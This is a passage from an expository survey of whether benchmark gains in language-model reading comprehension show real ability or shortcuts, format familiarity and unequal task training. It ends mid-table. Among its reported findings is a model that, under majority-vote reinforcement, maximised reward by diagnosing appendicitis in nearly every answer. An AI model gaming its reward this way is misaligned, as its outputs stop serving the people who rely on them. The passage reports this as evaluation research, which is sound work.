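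A dataset that teaches shortcuts can still help expose them. The model trained on TriviaQA was among the most dependent on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA's ranking of the models agreed best with the shortcut tests. Štefánik and colleagues could not fully explain this, though they suspect that unusual formatting made SearchQA and Natural Questions poor tests. They compared few models and only five shortcuts, so the exact correlations are uncertain. The paper also gives slightly lower values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA.

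Their method can also test a gain directly. Developers can split a second dataset into questions that a known shortcut solves and questions that it doesn't, then compare the new model with the baseline on each part. If the new model beats the baseline only on the questions that the shortcut solves, its higher score on the second dataset is not evidence of better reading. Contrast sets can then test for shortcuts that nobody has identified yet.

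## Familiarity with the task, and whether fine-tuning teaches or reveals

A dataset with new passages and new writers can still contain a familiar kind of question. A model trained on thousands of four-option questions will reliably answer with one of four letters. A model with less practice may read just as well but respond to the same prompt by adding a fifth option. The first model's advantage comes from task familiarity.

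This kind of practice differs from contamination. A model that has trained on the question about why the Lenby fishermen complained may simply have memorized that the answer is B. Training on similar questions about other towns gives a model practice at the task without exposing it to any test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but warn that it distorts comparisons when some models have had more of it than others.

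Models can get this practice without anyone fine-tuning them on a benchmark. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data (requests paired with good responses) in their pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of pretraining text partly by checking benchmark scores.

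When researchers compared BERT with older networks on SQuAD, both had trained on SQuAD's questions, so they had roughly equal practice. Practice is much less equal when researchers compare a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, as they did with ELECTRA and GPT-4o on ReCAM.

### Giving 56 models the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because developers began to mention the practices above in their reports at about that time.

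Newer models may also have used more computing power, so the researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute (6 × parameters × training tokens) and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute, and c_e is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing.
- α is the rate at which accuracy rises with log C beyond that point.
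- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- ε is random noise.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other question-answering benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples.

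| Groups compared | Difference on MMLU | Difference on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer and older models, after the same task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Those two groups, after further task training for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared after equal training. The last two rows come from a check in which the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models to create a similar lead over the originals, then removed it by training both further.

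Neither benchmark is a reading test, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, by Wang and Heckel, describes the training questions supplied with MMLU as largely reading comprehension. Practice on mostly reading-comprehension questions therefore seems to have been enough to remove a 7-point lead on a test of knowledge.

Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after this much training, so the training had not simply made all models alike. The fine-tuning settings did not favour the older models. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU, the difference stayed at 0.5 points.

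The newer models' original lead on GSM8K may not have come only from familiarity with a format. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model some mathematics, and the newer models may have learned it earlier from similar material. If so, their lead was partly a real difference in ability, which the older models then made up.

### The same questions in a different format

Researchers can separate format from knowledge on multiple-choice tests by asking the same questions in a different format. Prompts for ARC and HellaSwag usually don't list the options. Instead, the testing software checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on both benchmarks this way, then again with four lettered options in the prompt.

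| Difference between newer and older models | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Lettered options in the prompt | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lettered options, after the same task training | 1.4 | 0.9 |

On MMLU, they made the opposite change, scoring models by the probability they gave each answer instead of asking them to choose a letter. The newer models' lead over older ones fell from about 7 points to under 1. Better knowledge or memorised test answers should have helped the newer models in both formats, so apparently they were just better at choosing a letter.

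The third row also suggests that the practice questions don't have to resemble the test closely. MMLU's practice questions include some from ARC's training set but none from HellaSwag's, yet nearly all of the difference on HellaSwag also disappeared after the models trained on them.

Developers could test a gain on RACE in the same way. If the new model outperforms the old one only when the prompt lists the answer options, it has probably improved at multiple choice rather than at reading.

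Unequal training on the task can also make a whole family of models look incapable. Every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2. After all three families received equal training on the task, their accuracy rose with compute in much the same way.

### Rankings on 24 benchmarks

Train-before-test means giving every model the same task training before comparing scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They fine-tuned each model separately on up to 50,000 of each benchmark's own training questions. For each of the 1,464 model-benchmark pairs, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on validation questions.

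They then ranked the models on every benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. The average τ over the 276 pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 pairs. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs in the same order on two benchmarks is (1 + τ)/2, so the average share rose from 76% to 88%. The largest change they highlight was on NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions without passages, where average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

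Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares ordinary testing to an exam for which some students happen to have taken a matching course. Someone who plans to use a model without further training still needs the ordinary scores, but scores after equal training are more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune, because they show which model adapts best.

The improvement looks less helpful for measuring reading in particular. Zhang and colleagues group BoolQ, OpenBookQA, NQ-Open and two parts of ARC together as question answering.

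| Average τ between rankings | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering with question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Question answering with medicine | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Question answering with language understanding | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Question answering with mathematics | 0.55 | 0.73 |

After equal training, the question-answering benchmarks agreed with the medical ones almost as well as with each other, so although convergent validity had improved, there was little sign of discriminant validity. One statistical factor now accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. According to Zhang, this factor correlates strongly with pretraining compute, but it is unclear what the factor consists of. A model that ranks higher on BoolQ after equal training is therefore probably stronger in general, rather than specifically better at reading.

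Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than 20% of the models, so the 24 they used were not a random selection.

### Alignment from a single example

Train-before-test also needs suitable training questions, and the choice of questions can affect the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Developers with several candidate training sets could therefore pick the one that gives their model the highest score.

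Wang and Heckel therefore replaced the training set with two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make such answers more probable:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, and the program rewards correct answers in the right format.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that agree with it.

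The second stage trains on the test questions but not their answers. To find out whether this inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. Replacing the single example used in the first stage changed accuracy by less than one point.

They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that its fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After both stages, the base model nearly matched the average of the fine-tuned versions and beat several of them. The base version of a three-billion-parameter Llama model had scored 0.6% on MATH500, and a fine-tuned version had scored 50.0%. After both stages, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the lead fell from 49 points to 6.

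But the starting scores came from earlier papers, so different prompts or limits on answer length could account for part of the change, including the fine-tuned model's small drop.

One kind of fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. It had trained on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can improve reasoning in a way that still shows when all models are equally prepared for the task.

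Wang and Heckel also tried the method on a medical benchmark that is closer to reading comprehension, in which a model must name a patient's disease from their history, examination findings and test results. Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9%, which was worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B's rose from 69.4% to 86%. But when they skipped the first stage for another model, it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Majority voting rewards agreement among a model's responses, so a model can maximize its reward by always giving the same answer.

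### What equal preparation can't rule out

Fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's official training questions makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures reading, because every model may have learned the same artefacts from those questions. Some of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks are known to have this problem. On HellaSwag, a model often found the right ending without seeing the description, and on OpenBookQA, BERT did much worse on questions from new writers.

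Suppose a cue gives away the answer to half of the questions in a benchmark, and developers fine-tune a small and a large model on the same training set. Two quite different outcomes produce the same scores:

| | With the cue | Without the cue | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1, small model | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Outcome 1, large model | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Outcome 2, small model | 80% | 50% | 65% |
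| Outcome 2, large model | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The large model leads by 10 points in both outcomes. In outcome 1, its whole lead comes from questions that the cue doesn't answer. In outcome 2, it is only better at using the cue. The developers can't tell which happened by doing more training of the same kind, but they might by removing or editing the passage.

Agreement between benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that learns cues quickly may do so on many benchmarks and would then rank high on all of them.

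### Teaching and eliciting

A single solved problem can't teach a model much mathematics, and the votes in Wang and Heckel's second stage contain only the model's own answers. If the Llama model's rise from 0.6% to 40.5% is even roughly right, most of the gain must have come from eliciting an ability the model already had.

Fine-tuning on a reading benchmark may also mostly bring out an ability the model already had. The score after fine-tuning could then be a fairer measure of the model's reading than the score before it, but developers would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning had made the model a better reader. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, the original model already had the ability if some suitable prompt would have brought it out.

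Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to tell whether training elicits a capability or creates one. They define a model's accessible support as the set of responses it can produce in practice within a limited number of attempts. Training elicits a capability if it makes responses in this set more frequent, and creates one if it adds responses that were previously out of reach. The limit is necessary because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability.

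Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original version. The ideal outcome of such training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀(y|x) is the original probability of response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) is the new one. R is the reward, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

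Suppose a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. The odds rise from 0.02/0.98 to about 3, which is a probability of 75%. The model has gained 73 points without giving any answer that it could not give before. If the original probability were zero, it would stay at zero, because training only multiplies the odds.

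This suggests a test. Before fine-tuning, ask the model the same question many times and see whether the right answer ever appears. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 2%, a hundred attempts will include a right answer 87% of the time. If p is 0.01%, a hundred attempts will include one only 1% of the time, but ten thousand will include one 63% of the time. Whether training "created" the ability therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Li and Liu accept this in their position paper, which has no experiments.

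The test also works badly for many reading benchmarks. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. On span questions, a model given enough tries could name every person in the passage. Testers would have to sample equally often without the passage or with a different question, and count only the successes beyond that baseline. The test can't be run on a network like BERT, because BERT can't mark an answer until it has a trained answer layer.

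Li and Liu also warn against inferring from the training method whether fine-tuning teaches a new ability or reveals an existing one. Reinforcement learning that stays near the original model may only make that model's rare successes more common. Imitating examples may add something new if the examples come from a more capable source, which would fit the lasting lead of DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

### A reading gain from training on names

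Fine-tuning on a different task sometimes raises a reading score. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned language models to copy a sentence and mark the names of people, places and organisations in it. They then tested two of the models on general benchmarks, including DROP, whose reading questions often require counting or arithmetic.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
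|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 33.2 and 58.7 | 15.7 and 61.1 |
| MMLU | 68.8 and 67.1 | 73.4 and 72.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.7 and 80.4 | 76.6 and 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 72.5 and 70.7 | 65.4 and 68.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.2 and 37.0 | 47.5 and 45.0 |

Scores on DROP rose by 25.5 points for Llama and 45.3 for Qwen, while no other score changed by more than 4.4 points. Zhan and colleagues suggest that answers in DROP often contain names, so practice at finding names made the models' answers more precise. They did not test this explanation.

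The answer format seems at least as likely a cause. Before the training, Qwen scored 15.7 on DROP but solved 77% of GSM8K's word problems, which also require reading and arithmetic. A model that read so badly would hardly do that. Suppose instead that it answered every question on DROP correctly but put each one-word answer into a sentence of 12 tokens. Precision would be 1/12 and recall 1, so its F1 would be

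2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 points. The training examples contained no explanations or remarks, so the models may have learned to leave these out. The scores also moved in the way we would expect from equal preparation. Llama was 17 points ahead before the training, and afterwards Qwen was 2 points ahead.

Existing answers could help decide between the explanations. If the gain came from better recognition of names, scores should rise mostly on questions whose answer is a name and little on those whose answer is a number. If it came from format, scores should rise on both. A human or a language model could also grade the original long answers to show how many were correct.

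Zhan and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the form of an answer can matter even after fine-tuning. On two standard datasets, the eight models averaged 91.9 F1 when they marked names with brackets inside the sentence, but 53.9 when they had to list each name with the positions of its first and last characters. The second format also requires counting characters, which has little to do with recognising names.

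### Two diagnostics from how-to instructions

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a gain from training came only from learning the format. Its benchmark has 7,000 goals, such as cooking a stew or checking a car seat as airline baggage. A model writes the steps for each goal, and a second model judges whether they contain a mistake that would prevent success. Reinforcement learning on similar goals raised the scores of three models by 10 to 13 points.

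The judge tended to favour longer answers, so Chang and colleagues rewarded models for staying close to the length of a reference answer. Without this reward, Qwen3-8B rose from 38.5% to 67.0% and wrote answers about 50% longer than the references. With it, the model reached 48.6%, so 18 of the 28 points it had seemed to gain disappeared when its answers stayed short.

In their first diagnostic, they applied the same training to versions of one model, OLMo 3 7B, from earlier and later in its pretraining. Training it to imitate example answers added 3.4 to 5.4 points to each version. The reinforcement learning that followed added 3.6 points to a version with 10% of its pretraining and 20.3 points to the fully pretrained one.

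If reinforcement learning had taught only a format, the early version should have gained about as much as the late one. The late version's larger gain suggests that this training draws on something from pretraining. But the diagnostic doesn't fully settle whether the training reveals an ability or teaches one, because a better-pretrained network may also learn new things faster.

Other measurements support the view that format was not the main limit. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the share of answers with the wrong number of steps fell from 9.4% to 2.4% within the first twentieth of pretraining. Over the rest of pretraining, that share changed little, while the model's score rose from 13% to 32%.

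For the second diagnostic, they trained Qwen3-8B on all 14 topics or on only one, and tested it on all of them:

| Training topics | Gain on all topics | Gain on science | Gain on food |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 10.1 points | 6.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Science, mathematics and technology | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Food and dining | 5.6 | 1.9 | 8.1 |

Every topic uses the same format, so a gain from format alone should be about equally large after any of these runs. Training on science did almost as well as training on everything, but training on food did not, and food training helped little with science. Format therefore can't easily explain the whole gain, but either format or a general improvement in planning could explain the 5 or 6 points that both single-topic runs produced. Each topic has 500 questions, so the single-topic figures are uncertain by a few points.

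Chang and colleagues also compared practice on the task with exposure to the source material. They repeated some of the web pages behind their questions up to ten times late in pretraining, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on those questions by at most 3.3 points and a 32-billion-parameter model's by at most 6.1. Practising the task had raised the scores of the models they trained that way by at least 10 points.

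### Learning curves, format-only training and new topics

Developers could run similar tests on a reading-comprehension gain, although how-to instructions are a different task. The table gives the results we would expect in two simple cases.

| Test | Fine-tuning taught only the answer format | Fine-tuning taught the model to read better |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | Scores rise after a few examples, then level off | Scores keep rising over thousands of examples |
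| Format-only training | Produces nearly the whole gain | Produces a small part of it |
| Topics left out of training | Gain as large as on trained topics | Large gain if the skill is general, small if it is tied to a topic |

A learning curve plots the score against the number of training examples. A steep early rise suggests that the model only needed to learn what kind of answer to give. But shortcuts can also produce a steep rise. Lai and colleagues found that BERT learned shortcut questions faster than challenging ones. Testers can check for this by plotting separate curves for questions that a known shortcut can answer and those it can't.

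A slow rise in scores doesn't prove that a model is learning to read, either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested older models at several points while fine-tuning them for MMLU. Without fine-tuning, models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining to do better than guessing. After 6,400 examples the threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹, and after 64,000 it fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰. Some small models therefore needed tens of thousands of examples to beat chance. They may have been learning partly how to choose an answer letter, since small models strongly tend to pick option A.

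Format-only training uses examples that have the right form but teach almost nothing about reading. For SQuAD, developers could write one-sentence passages, such as "The key is in the drawer", and ask where the key is. For multiple choice, they could ask the model to return the letter of the option that repeats a given word. Random answers would be a poor substitute because they could teach the model to ignore the passage.

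Suppose a model scores 40% before any training, 62% after format-only training and 70% after full fine-tuning. Learning the format accounts for up to 22 of the 30 points gained. The other 8 could come from better reading, learning the question writers' habits or more practice with the format. The developers would need to test the model on edited passages to distinguish these causes. They should also give the baseline the same format-only training, because its score may rise by as much as the new model's.

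Testing a model on topics left out of its training is most informative when the gain doesn't carry over to them. If a model fine-tuned on questions about sport improves on sport but not on medicine, it has learned something about sport or about that set of questions. If it improves equally on both, it may have learned a general reading skill or only to give short answers. Comparing it with a model trained only on the answer format can help distinguish these, because a model that has learned only to give short answers should do no better on medicine than the format-trained model.

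Developers can also leave some kinds of question out of training. They could train a model on questions about who did something and where, then test it on questions about why. The format would stay the same, but the answers would require a different part of what Dunietz and colleagues think a reader should extract from a story. If the model improved more on the new questions than it would from format-only training, that would be better evidence that fine-tuning had improved its reading, provided that the new questions don't contain cues from the training questions.

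## The role of model size

Even when a new model and its baselines are fine-tuned equally, the new model is usually larger. One view is that larger models read better and so need shortcuts less. The opposing view is that larger models are better at finding patterns of every kind, including artefacts too subtle for a small model, and so exploit artefacts more. A 20-point lead for the larger model is good evidence of reading ability if the first view is right, but poor evidence if the second is.

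The two views predict different results on the controls:

| Test | Larger models need shortcuts less | Larger models exploit artefacts more |
|---|---|---|
| Passage removed | Score stays roughly level as size grows | Score rises with size, almost as fast as the full score |
| Contrast sets | Larger models lose less when an edit changes the answer | Larger models lose more |
| Other datasets | The lead over smaller models persists | The lead shrinks where the artefacts differ |

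Both explanations can be partly true, since a model may be good at guessing without the passage and still use the passage when it has one. Removing the passage is the least decisive of the three tests, because general knowledge also grows with size. Balepur and colleagues found that larger LLaMA-2 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, were more accurate when given only the answer options, but larger models may also be better at working out the missing question. In Li and colleagues' test on fresh news, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 23 points higher than the 1-billion version without the article and 37 points higher with it, so the larger model was better at guessing and also gained more from the article.

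### Learning from rare exceptions

The best-known evidence for the first view comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on MNLI, an inference dataset in which a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. They then tested the models on HANS, whose sentence pairs were built to break this rule. In one pair, the first sentence is that the actors who advised the manager saw the tourists, and the second, which doesn't follow, is that the manager saw the tourists.

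| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

BERT-Large scored only 1.7 points higher than BERT-base on MNLI but 8.9 points higher on HANS, so its advantage was larger than the ordinary test, MNLI, showed. RoBERTa-Large scored 3 points higher than RoBERTa-base on HANS. RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT, also beat the much larger BERT-Large on HANS, so size was not the only thing that helped.

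To find the reason, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs that contradict the shortcut, starting with those that had the most overlap. MNLI has 393,000 training pairs, and in 727 of them every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the second does not follow. After the researchers had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others, but it also depended on the pairs that contradict the shortcut.

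This supports a weaker claim than the first view: larger and better-pretrained models need fewer exceptions to learn that a shortcut sometimes fails, but they still need some. A large model could therefore also learn the shortcut from a reading benchmark with almost no exceptions.

Some exceptions are also too hard to learn from a handful of cases. Tu and colleagues trained the same models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on PAWS, where two sentences contain the same words in a different order and often differ in meaning. All four pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, worse than guessing, and RoBERTa-large did no better than RoBERTa-base. The training data had only 247 comparable exceptions. Even with direct training on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, the models struggled to reach 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% on HANS.

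Training length also matters. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary validation score stops improving may therefore get a model that relies on the shortcut more than necessary.

### Size and transfer between reading datasets

MNLI and PAWS use single sentences, so results on reading datasets are more relevant. Awadalla and colleagues trained or prompted 350 models on SQuAD, with sizes from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. To keep architecture and pretraining text constant, they examined fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models of different sizes. Size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness, the amount by which a model's scores on other datasets exceed those predicted from its SQuAD score.

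Larger models did better on the other datasets by about as much as we would expect from their better SQuAD scores, so effective robustness changed little with size. This counts against the strong form of either view. If larger models owed their extra SQuAD points mainly to SQuAD's own artefacts, effective robustness should fall as size grows, and it should rise if size made models unusually independent of shortcuts.

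How researchers adapted a model mattered more than its size. With only a few training examples, models given a new answer layer transferred no better than fully fine-tuned ones, while models trained to write out the answer after a prompt transferred better. In the second group, the two GPT models with over a billion parameters were the most robust, but they also differed in architecture from the smaller models, so Awadalla and colleagues could not attribute their robustness to size. On SearchQA, most prompted models lost their usual advantage in transfer, but two large ones, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT, kept it.

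Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for too few passes, only two to five. Tu and colleagues' HANS results provide some support for this objection. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using artificial languages whose "sentences" are strings of symbols generated by a grammar. They gave the models example strings either in the prompt or during up to 50 passes of fine-tuning. A model passed the test if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than corrupted ones.

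On tasks with meaningless strings, larger models learned better from prompts, but size made no difference after fine-tuning. A large model's lead in a few-shot test may therefore come partly from learning the task faster from a few examples, and that lead may disappear once all the models are fine-tuned. But working with meaningless strings is very different from reading, because it doesn't draw on the knowledge of words and the world that a larger model might bring to a passage.

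That knowledge can make a model seem better at reading than it is. *RepLiQA* (2024) tested language models on documents they had not seen in training and on the much older TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, larger models did better both with and without the passage, so some of their advantage came from memory. On the unseen documents, the effect of size was mixed. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to infer the size of some commercial models from their names and prices.

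### Shortcuts planted in prompts

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, reached the opposite conclusion from Tu and colleagues. They gave models four solved examples, mostly of classifying reviews as positive or negative, and added a meaningless trigger word or sentence to every example with one of the two labels. They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that had learned to rely on the trigger would get these reviews wrong.

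Tang and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy. Their comparison of two GPT-2 models is weak evidence for this, because the smaller one scored close to chance on the original reviews and its accuracy had little room to fall. The OPT family provides a better test. Each average below is calculated from the losses Tang and colleagues report, over two triggers and either four classification datasets or two extraction datasets.

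| OPT model | Average loss, classification | Average loss, extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.2 points | 9.2 points |
| 2.7 billion | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 19.5 | 4.4 |
| 13 billion | 25.9 | 5.5 |

On classification, no trend appears until the largest model, and even that model lost the least in one of the eight comparisons. On extraction, the two larger models lost less than the two smaller ones. Extraction is closer to reading comprehension because the answer is a stretch of the text. One extraction task was to find the name of a film's director. The examples had marks around the director's name, but the test sentences had them around an actor's. Tang and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was weaker here because the marks did not always appear in the same place.

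Following the trigger also may not be a fault. Someone who has to work out what distinguishes the labels from four examples could reasonably notice that one group always ends in the same odd sentence. A model that is better at learning from examples should learn this pattern too, which would fit Ghosh and colleagues' finding about prompts. The losses shrank when Tang and colleagues supplied more examples.

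Shortcuts learned during fine-tuning are more relevant to fine-tuning gains. The open Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, share the same fine-tuning data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found accidental correlations in that data. For example, mathematics questions that opened with a character's backstory tended to have solutions in a particular format. The researchers added such features to new prompts and measured how much the answers changed. All three models had learned all three correlations tested. The smallest model followed them most consistently, but there was otherwise no clear pattern by size.

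These correlations affect an answer's style more than its correctness, and the three models differ somewhat in their later training. Still, this is one of the few comparisons of very differently sized models trained on the same flawed examples, and size neither removed the habit nor made it worse.

### Other tests within one family

*Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) varied a known cue by lengthening either the wrong or the right options in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The experiment involved no fine-tuning.

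| Model | Original | Wrong options longer | Right option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 60.3% | 36.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.7% | 55.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 85.4% | 75.6% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.5% | 53.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 78.8% | 70.6% | 93.6% |

All five models tended to choose longer options, and the tendency was stronger in the smaller models. The largest Qwen model led the smallest by 25 points on the original questions, by 39 when a wrong option was the longest, and by only 5 when the right option was the longest. A benchmark whose right options tend to be longer would therefore hide much of the larger model's advantage.

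The models start from different scores, so the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), are also a useful comparison. Lengthening the wrong options cut these odds by 62% for the smallest Qwen model, 55% for the middle one and 47% for the largest. The larger models were less affected on this measure too, but the difference is smaller than the drops of 24 and 10 points suggest.

Other cues give the opposite result. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones when word associations point the wrong way. To take an invented example, a ferry steered by a dentist is unlikely but possible, while a ferry steered by a harbour is impossible, even though "harbour" is more closely associated with "ferry". In the BLOOM family, the three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters all did better than those with 3 and 7 billion. The smallest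 XGLM model was the best of its family, and the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT beat the 13-billion one. Larger models may have learned these associations more thoroughly, since language models are trained to predict likely words.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) measured how much models benefit from seeing the answer options before they reason. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options, a larger benefit than small models got. But among reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, size was unrelated to the benefit. Most of these models scored above 90% with the options, so larger ones had room to improve only on the version without options. A large benefit doesn't prove that a model used a trick, because the options also show what kind of answer is expected, and a model too weak to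 solve a problem will gain little from them.

Prompts can distort size comparisons in the other direction. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems. Small models beat large ones on 115 of these (7.7%), mostly because the large models reasoned too much. The paper recommends prompts suited to each model size. Some of the 115 reversals may be due to chance, since a few would be expected among 1,485 problems. But where using the same prompt for every model does hold large models back, their few-shot scores understate their ability.

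### Gopher and the small models that beat it

In the comparisons so far, the larger model usually had the higher score, but in 2021 the reverse happened on RACE. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored 71.6% on the high-school questions in a few-shot test. A fine-tuned system built on ALBERT-XXL had already scored 90.5% with less than a thousandth as many parameters (223 million).

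*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on Gopher, left open whether such supervised systems were better at reading or relied on statistical patterns in the benchmark. It noted that people learn to read well without training on thousands of test questions. That is true, but the pupils who took these exams had probably practised on many test questions.

If ALBERT did rely on statistical patterns, they were subtler than simple word matching. Lai and colleagues' word-matching program scored 30.4% on the high-school part of RACE, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But Sugawara and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT-Large answered 43.2% of RACE questions correctly from function words alone, so RACE does contain subtler patterns.

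The comparison is also between a fine-tuned small model and an untuned large one, so the models differ in both size and fine-tuning. Gopher was limited to the solved examples that fit in 2,048 tokens, while RACE's training set has tens of thousands of questions.

Gopher's developers also found that the effect of size depended on the prompt. They normally listed the four options and took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability. When they instead left out the options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the smaller Gopher models improved and the largest got worse. GPT-3's 46.8% on the same questions came from the second method, so Gopher's 25-point lead over GPT-3 does not measure the benefit of extra parameters.

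Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), closed more than half of Gopher's gap to ALBERT without fine-tuning. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but trained on much more text. It scored 82.3% with the same style of prompt. Closing at least 11 of the 19 points therefore did not require RACE's training questions or a model larger than Gopher.

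By 2026 the puzzle had largely disappeared. Eltahir and colleagues measured 89.5% on RACE for Qwen2.5-7B and 96.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores still don't show whether ALBERT's gains came from real ability or adaptation to the dataset, because newer models may have been trained on RACE or similar tests, and Gemini got 67.4% without the passages. To find out, researchers would need to fine-tune the large model on the same questions as ALBERT, then test both models without the passages and with edited ones.

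### Do language models struggle with abstract words?

Results on ReCAM show a similar reversal. Even Gemma-2-9B scored 73.6%, far below the best fine-tuned score in the 2021 competition. Alhazmi and Jiang conclude from this that most large language models struggle to understand abstract meaning.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which fine-tuned system represents the small models:

| Fine-tuned system | Questions | Score | Lead over Gemma-2-9B |
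|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2021 competition | Test | 95.1% | 21.5 points |
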